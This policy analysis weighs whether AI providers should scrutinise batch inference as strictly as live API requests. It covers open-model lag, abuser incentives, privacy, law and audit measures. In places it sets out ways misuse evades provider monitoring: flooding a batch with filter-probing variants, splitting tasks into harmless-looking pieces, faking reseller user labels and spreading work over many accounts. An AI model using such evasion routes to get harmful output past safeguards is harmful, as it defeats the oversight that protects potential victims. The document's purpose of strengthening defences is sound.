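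Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. A single test can also mislead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports figures from Z.ai in which GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws. GLM-5.3 trailed both models at building working attacks.

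A lag of half a year matters for misuse that needs the best model, such as attacking a well-defended network, because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before anyone can look for them with an unmonitored model of the same strength. But this protection is limited. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. These hacking measurements don't establish how far open models lag in biology or chemistry, where a small difference in expertise could matter a great deal.

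Open models' lag hardly matters for spam, fake reviews and sorting private messages. AkiraBot used only GPT-4o mini, which open models surpassed long ago. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* similarly says that the weaker models sold on criminal forums are useful for phishing and simple malware, but less so for complex attacks that a model carries out by itself.

This weakens the argument that misuse will move to batch. The abuse that can most easily wait overnight is mostly simple, repetitive text work that open models already do well, and abuse that most needs a closed model is often interactive.

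Open models can also cost much less than half-price batch processing. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task with Claude and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek at its developer's prices. At half price, Claude would still cost 22 times as much. Those prices are for hosted access, where a company could monitor the requests. Running the largest open models privately takes expensive hardware and some expertise, so small-time abusers are more likely to use smaller models. About 41% of the models and copies that 10a Labs examined have 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and gaming computers.

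### Batch compared with the other routes

| Route | Who could notice | Main drawback for the abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Batch job on a paid account | The provider, which has every prompt in advance | Payment record; may lose the whole job at once |
| Free chat access through unofficial software | The provider, but as scattered free sessions | Small allowances; breaks when the product changes |
| Reseller | The reseller; the provider sees a mixture of users | Uncertain model quality and charges |
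| Stolen key | The provider and the key's owner | Ends when the owner cancels the key |
| Open model on private hardware | Nobody outside | Hardware, skill and a lag of some months |

Most outside abusers have little reason to move to batch. It requires a working account, it lets the provider see the whole job at once, and its main advantage is a discount that matters little on cheap models. Somebody whose live account is closed can often open or buy another and keep using the same software, as the distillation networks did when Anthropic banned their accounts. That takes less effort than switching to batch, and it doesn't depend on batches getting less scrutiny. This judgement is based on incentives and on what abusers have done elsewhere, since nobody has published a count of misuse moving from live requests to batches.

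Distillers are an exception. They want answers from the best closed models, so an open model is a poor substitute. The batch discount is substantial at their volume, and they don't need many of their answers right away. If they learned that a provider checked batches less closely, they would have the motive and the technical skill to move to batch.

Employees are another. Where a company's guardrail covers chat but not batch files, they can switch to batch files without a new account or a stolen key, and the company pays the bill. If they need the company's data, taking it to an outside service or a private machine may be riskier than using the approved account. All four conditions can then hold at once, although the gap is in the company's guardrail and the AI provider may still be monitoring the batch files.

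## Arguments for and against equal scrutiny

Distillers and company employees have reasons to exploit a gap between live and batch monitoring, even if most other abusers have easier options. "Equal scrutiny" may or may not close that gap, depending on what is made equal.

### What "equal" could mean

Equal scrutiny could mean applying the same rules to batch and interactive use, running the same filters, having the same chance of catching a given harm, or responding equally fast. The same rules largely apply already, since usage policies cover batch jobs. Any of the other three can hold without the others.

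The same filter and suspension rule can stop an attack much more often on a live API than in a batch. Suppose an abuser writes 500 versions of one forbidden question, each with a 1% chance of slipping past the filter, and the provider suspends any account after 20 blocked requests. On the live API, the abuser succeeds only if at least one of the first 20 versions gets through, a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In a batch, all 500 versions may run before anyone counts the blocks, in which case the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

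If the provider instead counts the blocks before releasing the file, it will find about 495 and can withhold everything. Batch is then the safer channel, even with the same filter.

The same response time can also have different effects, because a review fast enough to interrupt a week-long campaign of live requests may come too late to stop a batch job.

The chance of catching a given harm matters most to potential victims, but it is the hardest to verify. A provider can confirm in an afternoon that the same filter runs on both the batch and interactive channels, but measuring catch rates takes an experiment for each kind of harm.

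### The same scrutiny for both channels

One argument for equal scrutiny is that working malware does the same damage whether a model wrote it in ten seconds or overnight, so a rule that treats the two requests differently does not help the victim. Another is that a known gap in monitoring attracts misuse, because an abuser who finds it can tell others.

LiteLLM supports equal scrutiny for customer guardrails, with a feature that checks batch files as strictly as chats. No one appears to have argued in print that providers should apply equal scrutiny in their own monitoring of batches. The closest example is Anthropic's retention rule for its most capable models, which applies on every platform that offers them.

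Critics of equal scrutiny could argue that misuse may be much rarer in batches. If 1 in 1,000 free chats were harmful but only 1 in 100,000 batch requests, someone reading random samples would find 100 times as many harmful requests per hour in the chats. This is a good reason to assign more reviewers to chats, but not to leave an existing automated filter off batches, since running it there may add only a few percent to the computing bill. The low rate in batches could also be partly the result of the filter.

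Another objection is that the evidence for displacement is weak, so few abusers may ever exploit a gap in monitoring. But even a gap that attracts very few people can matter, because one person who obtains a usable weapon recipe could cause serious harm.

Exact parity would also make no use of the extra time that batches allow for checking. Parity is easier to defend as a minimum, where every check on live requests also runs on batches and the provider can add more.

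### More scrutiny for batches

A stronger position is that batches need closer checks than live requests. No one seems to have argued for this in print, but two arguments support it. A single batch could produce 100,000 fraudulent emails and so reach far more people than one live request. A thorough check would also inconvenience the customer little, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer.

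The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives some official support to the premise about volume. It lists "scalability" as a possible source of serious risk and gives high-volume data processing as an example. But it also lists rapid inference, which is more typical of live use.

A live API can handle high volumes too, so a fraud ring that faced tougher batch checks could send the same 100,000 prompts live to Claude Haiku 5.5 for about $15 more than in a batch. A provider could respond by applying the extra checks to any account that sends more than, say, 50,000 requests a day on any channel. That would deal with volume, but the rule would then apply to live and batch requests alike.

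The argument from delay is stronger, because it doesn't apply to live requests. Some batch customers have deadlines, such as a shop that needs new product descriptions online by 8 a.m. The provider could meet most of these deadlines by promising to finish its checks within the existing 24-hour limit, though a job that already takes 23 hours would leave little time for them.

### Scrutiny set by risk

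Under a risk-based approach, the provider decides how closely to check a job by asking what the model can do, who the customer is and what the task involves. The value of an extra check is roughly

value = n × p × h × g − c

where n is the number of requests, p the share that are harmful, h the average harm each would cause, g the additional share of harmful requests that the check would stop, and c its cost. With invented figures for two jobs of 100,000 requests:

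| | New customer, model skilled at hacking | Long-standing hospital customer, small model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests expected | 10 | 0.1 |
| Average harm of each | $50,000 | $500 |
| Additional share stopped | 30% | 30% |
| Harm prevented | $150,000 | $15 |
| Cost of the check | $60 | $60 |

The check is clearly worthwhile for the first job but not for the second, whether the requests are live or batched. The channel matters only if it changes a quantity in the formula, for example by making a check cheaper.

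This position has the most support in practice. Anthropic's compulsory retention depends on a model's capabilities, and the company plans to extend it to future models of similar strength. It already kept the prompts of people who use its consumer apps, so the rule brought its treatment of some business customers closer to that of consumers. Google's logging rules also depend on the model and the contract. The EU code includes the principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

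A provider often lacks the information this approach needs. It cannot see a reseller's users, and a thief using a hospital's API key looks like the hospital. The provider can partly make up for this by reassessing customers when their behaviour changes, such as when a quiet account suddenly submits 100,000 requests.

Google's exemptions for customers with a master agreement have a related problem. These customers may be larger and better-known companies, but they may also just have more bargaining power, and the agreement does not prevent misuse by a dishonest employee.

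Exempting low-risk work could also create the kind of known gap that worries supporters of parity. How serious the gap is depends on whether abusers can fake what qualifies them for an exemption. Someone who needs an advanced model's hacking skill can't get it from a weaker, exempt model, but can steal the identity of a trusted, exempt customer. Model capability is therefore a more reliable basis for exemptions than customer identity. But capability works badly as a criterion for spam, which small models write well, so a risk-based system also has to consider volume.

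### Restraint in checking bulk files

A single batch file can hold the medical notes of 100,000 patients or every email in a lawsuit. Each additional copy, log or reviewer increases the risk of a leak, so supporters of restraint want providers to check such files no more than necessary.

OpenAI makes a related argument, though about zero data retention rather than batches. It says that its customers handle health data, financial records and confidential business plans, and that compulsory retention can conflict with their security obligations or their promises to the people they serve. The Next Web adds that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and separate rules for health and financial records may make it awkward for European companies to approve retention by a provider.

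Patient notes are just as private in a live request as in a batch, so privacy alone doesn't justify giving batches less scrutiny. A defender of lighter scrutiny can answer that a batch gathers many notes in one place, where a single mistake could expose them all.

Privacy is a stronger argument against storing text and letting people read it than against filtering, because a classifier can check a prompt without storing it or showing it to anyone. A provider could therefore run the same filters on batch and interactive requests while strictly limiting who may open a batch file.

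The other argument for restraint is that a false alarm can stop a whole job. If a provider stopped every batch at its first flag, the chance of stopping a harmless job would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the false positive rate and n the number of requests. Even if f were only 0.05%, the provider would stop 39% of harmless jobs with 1,000 requests and 99% of those with 10,000.

Withholding only the flagged answers avoids most of this damage. At the same rate, a hospital with 100,000 notes would receive about 99,950 answers on time. But classifier mistakes aren't spread evenly, so if the hospital is sorting notes by urgency, the missing 50 may include the overdose cases it most needs to find. A provider that withholds answers should therefore list them clearly and offer a quick appeal, which it can do without weakening its filters.

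### Whether the law takes a side

The main duties in the EU's AI Act and in three American state laws don't depend on whether a customer uses a live or a batch API.

| Law | Access that counts | Internal use | Research or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | API, download, cloud and other means | Partly exempt, but not for the riskiest models | Exempt if solely for research before release |
| California SB 53 | Any third-party use | Regular risk summaries to the state | Access mainly for development or evaluation isn't "deployment" |
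| New York RAISE Act | Any third-party use | Regular risk summaries to the state | As in California; academic research at New York universities is exempt |
| Illinois SB 315 | Any third-party use | Regular risk summaries to the state | As in California, plus access mainly for research |

#### The EU's rules

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55* of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires their providers to assess and reduce serious risks from the models' development, sale or use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company places a model on the market when it first makes it available through an API, a download, a cloud service or other means. The law firm Freshfields lists further examples from the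 Commission, including copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. A provider therefore couldn't avoid these duties by offering a model only for batch inference.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. Its signatories agree to choose safeguards that suit how they distribute a model, such as filtering inputs and outputs or limiting API access to vetted users. A signatory that left batches unfiltered would have to justify the remaining risk, but the code doesn't require the same filters for batch and interactive use. The code is about risks specific to the most advanced models, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or large-scale cyberattacks. Fake hotel reviews, which a small model can write, would probably fall outside it.

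#### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "deploy". A developer deploys a model when it lets somebody outside the company use, change or copy it, or build it into another program. This definition applies equally to batch and live access. It appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before the governor signed it.

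These laws concern catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the developers write much of its content themselves. A company whose framework promised to monitor all API traffic for weapons-related requests could violate that framework by skipping batches. New York's penalty for such a violation is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Promising less reduces the legal risk, which gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague.

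The laws exclude many intermediaries. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models aren't "frontier developers" under New York's law. A reseller that removes its users' names from batch files would therefore have no duties under that law.

#### Internal and research use

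The exemptions matter most for a developer's own unattended runs. *Recital 97* of the AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. It also excludes models used solely for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

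That last exclusion is now in dispute. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was looking into the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that some lawyers think the research exemption puts such tests beyond the Act. Formal investigations could open in December, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A ruling on the exemption would affect how much legal pressure developers face to monitor their own offline work.

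The state laws address internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents, but the thresholds are high. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so similar incidents would probably not qualify on the basis of harm.

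The exemption for evaluation applies when a developer gives an unreleased model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing, because the developer hasn't deployed the model. It doesn't cover a model on general sale, which remains deployed even if many customers use batches to run evaluations.

### Practical measures

Five measures could reduce differences between channels without waiting for new laws.

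| Measure | Gap it would close | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish which filters run on each endpoint | Customers can't tell whether batches pass through fewer filters | Staff time and legal exposure |
| Hold results when a job has too many flags | Customers can collect harmful output before a review | Delays and reviewers' time |
| Require labels for end users | Providers can't separate a reseller's users | Software changes and more personal data |
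| Verify customers before granting large quotas | Unknown customers can run very large jobs | Slower sign-up and some excluded customers |
| Send test jobs through every channel | Nobody has published a comparison | Expert time, plus about $100 in API charges per test |

OpenAI already publishes a table of data retention by endpoint, and a provider could add columns showing which endpoints are covered by blocking classifiers, offline review and checks across requests. Such tables would settle whether AWS's account-wide guardrails and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing cover batches. They could also show abusers any gaps in coverage. A provider can reduce that risk by fixing gaps before it publishes and by stating only whether a filter runs, not its thresholds. Abusers can find a missing filter by experiment even without a table, while an honest customer may never think to look for one.

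If a provider holds flagged results until someone reviews them, the work of reviewing depends on how many harmless jobs it stops. If false flags were independent, an alarm set three standard deviations above normal would stop about 14 of every 10,000 harmless jobs. Reading 20 flagged items from each, at a minute per item, would take less than five hours. But false flags tend to cluster, so a more realistic figure might be 1% of jobs. Review would then take about 33 hours per 10,000 jobs, or a day's work for four or five people, which a large provider can afford.

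An abuser can be much easier to spot if resellers honestly label each request with the end user who sent it. In the earlier example, a reseller spread 200 harmful requests over 20 accounts and no account stood out. If one person had sent all 200, along with 100 harmless requests, labels would let the provider see about 191 flags for that person, compared with about three for a harmless user who sent 300 requests. But a criminal reseller can invent labels. Providers could look for implausible patterns, such as a new user for every request, but a careful reseller could avoid them. Compulsory labels would therefore help mainly with lawful intermediaries such as DigitalOcean.

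Requiring customers to verify their identity before running huge jobs would deter a lone fraudster with a stolen card, but distillers could avoid the check by using many small accounts. The Alibaba-linked operation peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day. If each unverified account had been limited to 1,000 requests a day, the operators would have needed only about 3,000 accounts to reach that peak, fewer than they already had. With a limit of 100, they would have needed about 30,000, but students and small start-ups would also have to prove who they are before doing modest work. Verification is more useful when combined with checks for accounts that act together.

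**Auditing each channel.** The controlled test of live and batch refusals described earlier would compare the filters for about $100 in API charges, or about $1,200 a year if repeated monthly. With the provider's permission, auditors could also measure two things that a list of filters doesn't show. They could submit a task split into harmless-looking pieces to compare how often each channel catches it, and they could plant a clearly harmful job on each channel and record how many hours pass before somebody responds.

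Some legal groundwork for audits exists. Signatories to the EU code agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against those who follow set conditions, but the code doesn't specify tests of every endpoint. In Illinois, large developers will need a yearly independent audit from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the law and related internal controls, so an auditor might never submit a batch unless the developer's own framework made batch monitoring relevant. The public may also learn little from the audit, because developers can redact the published report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.
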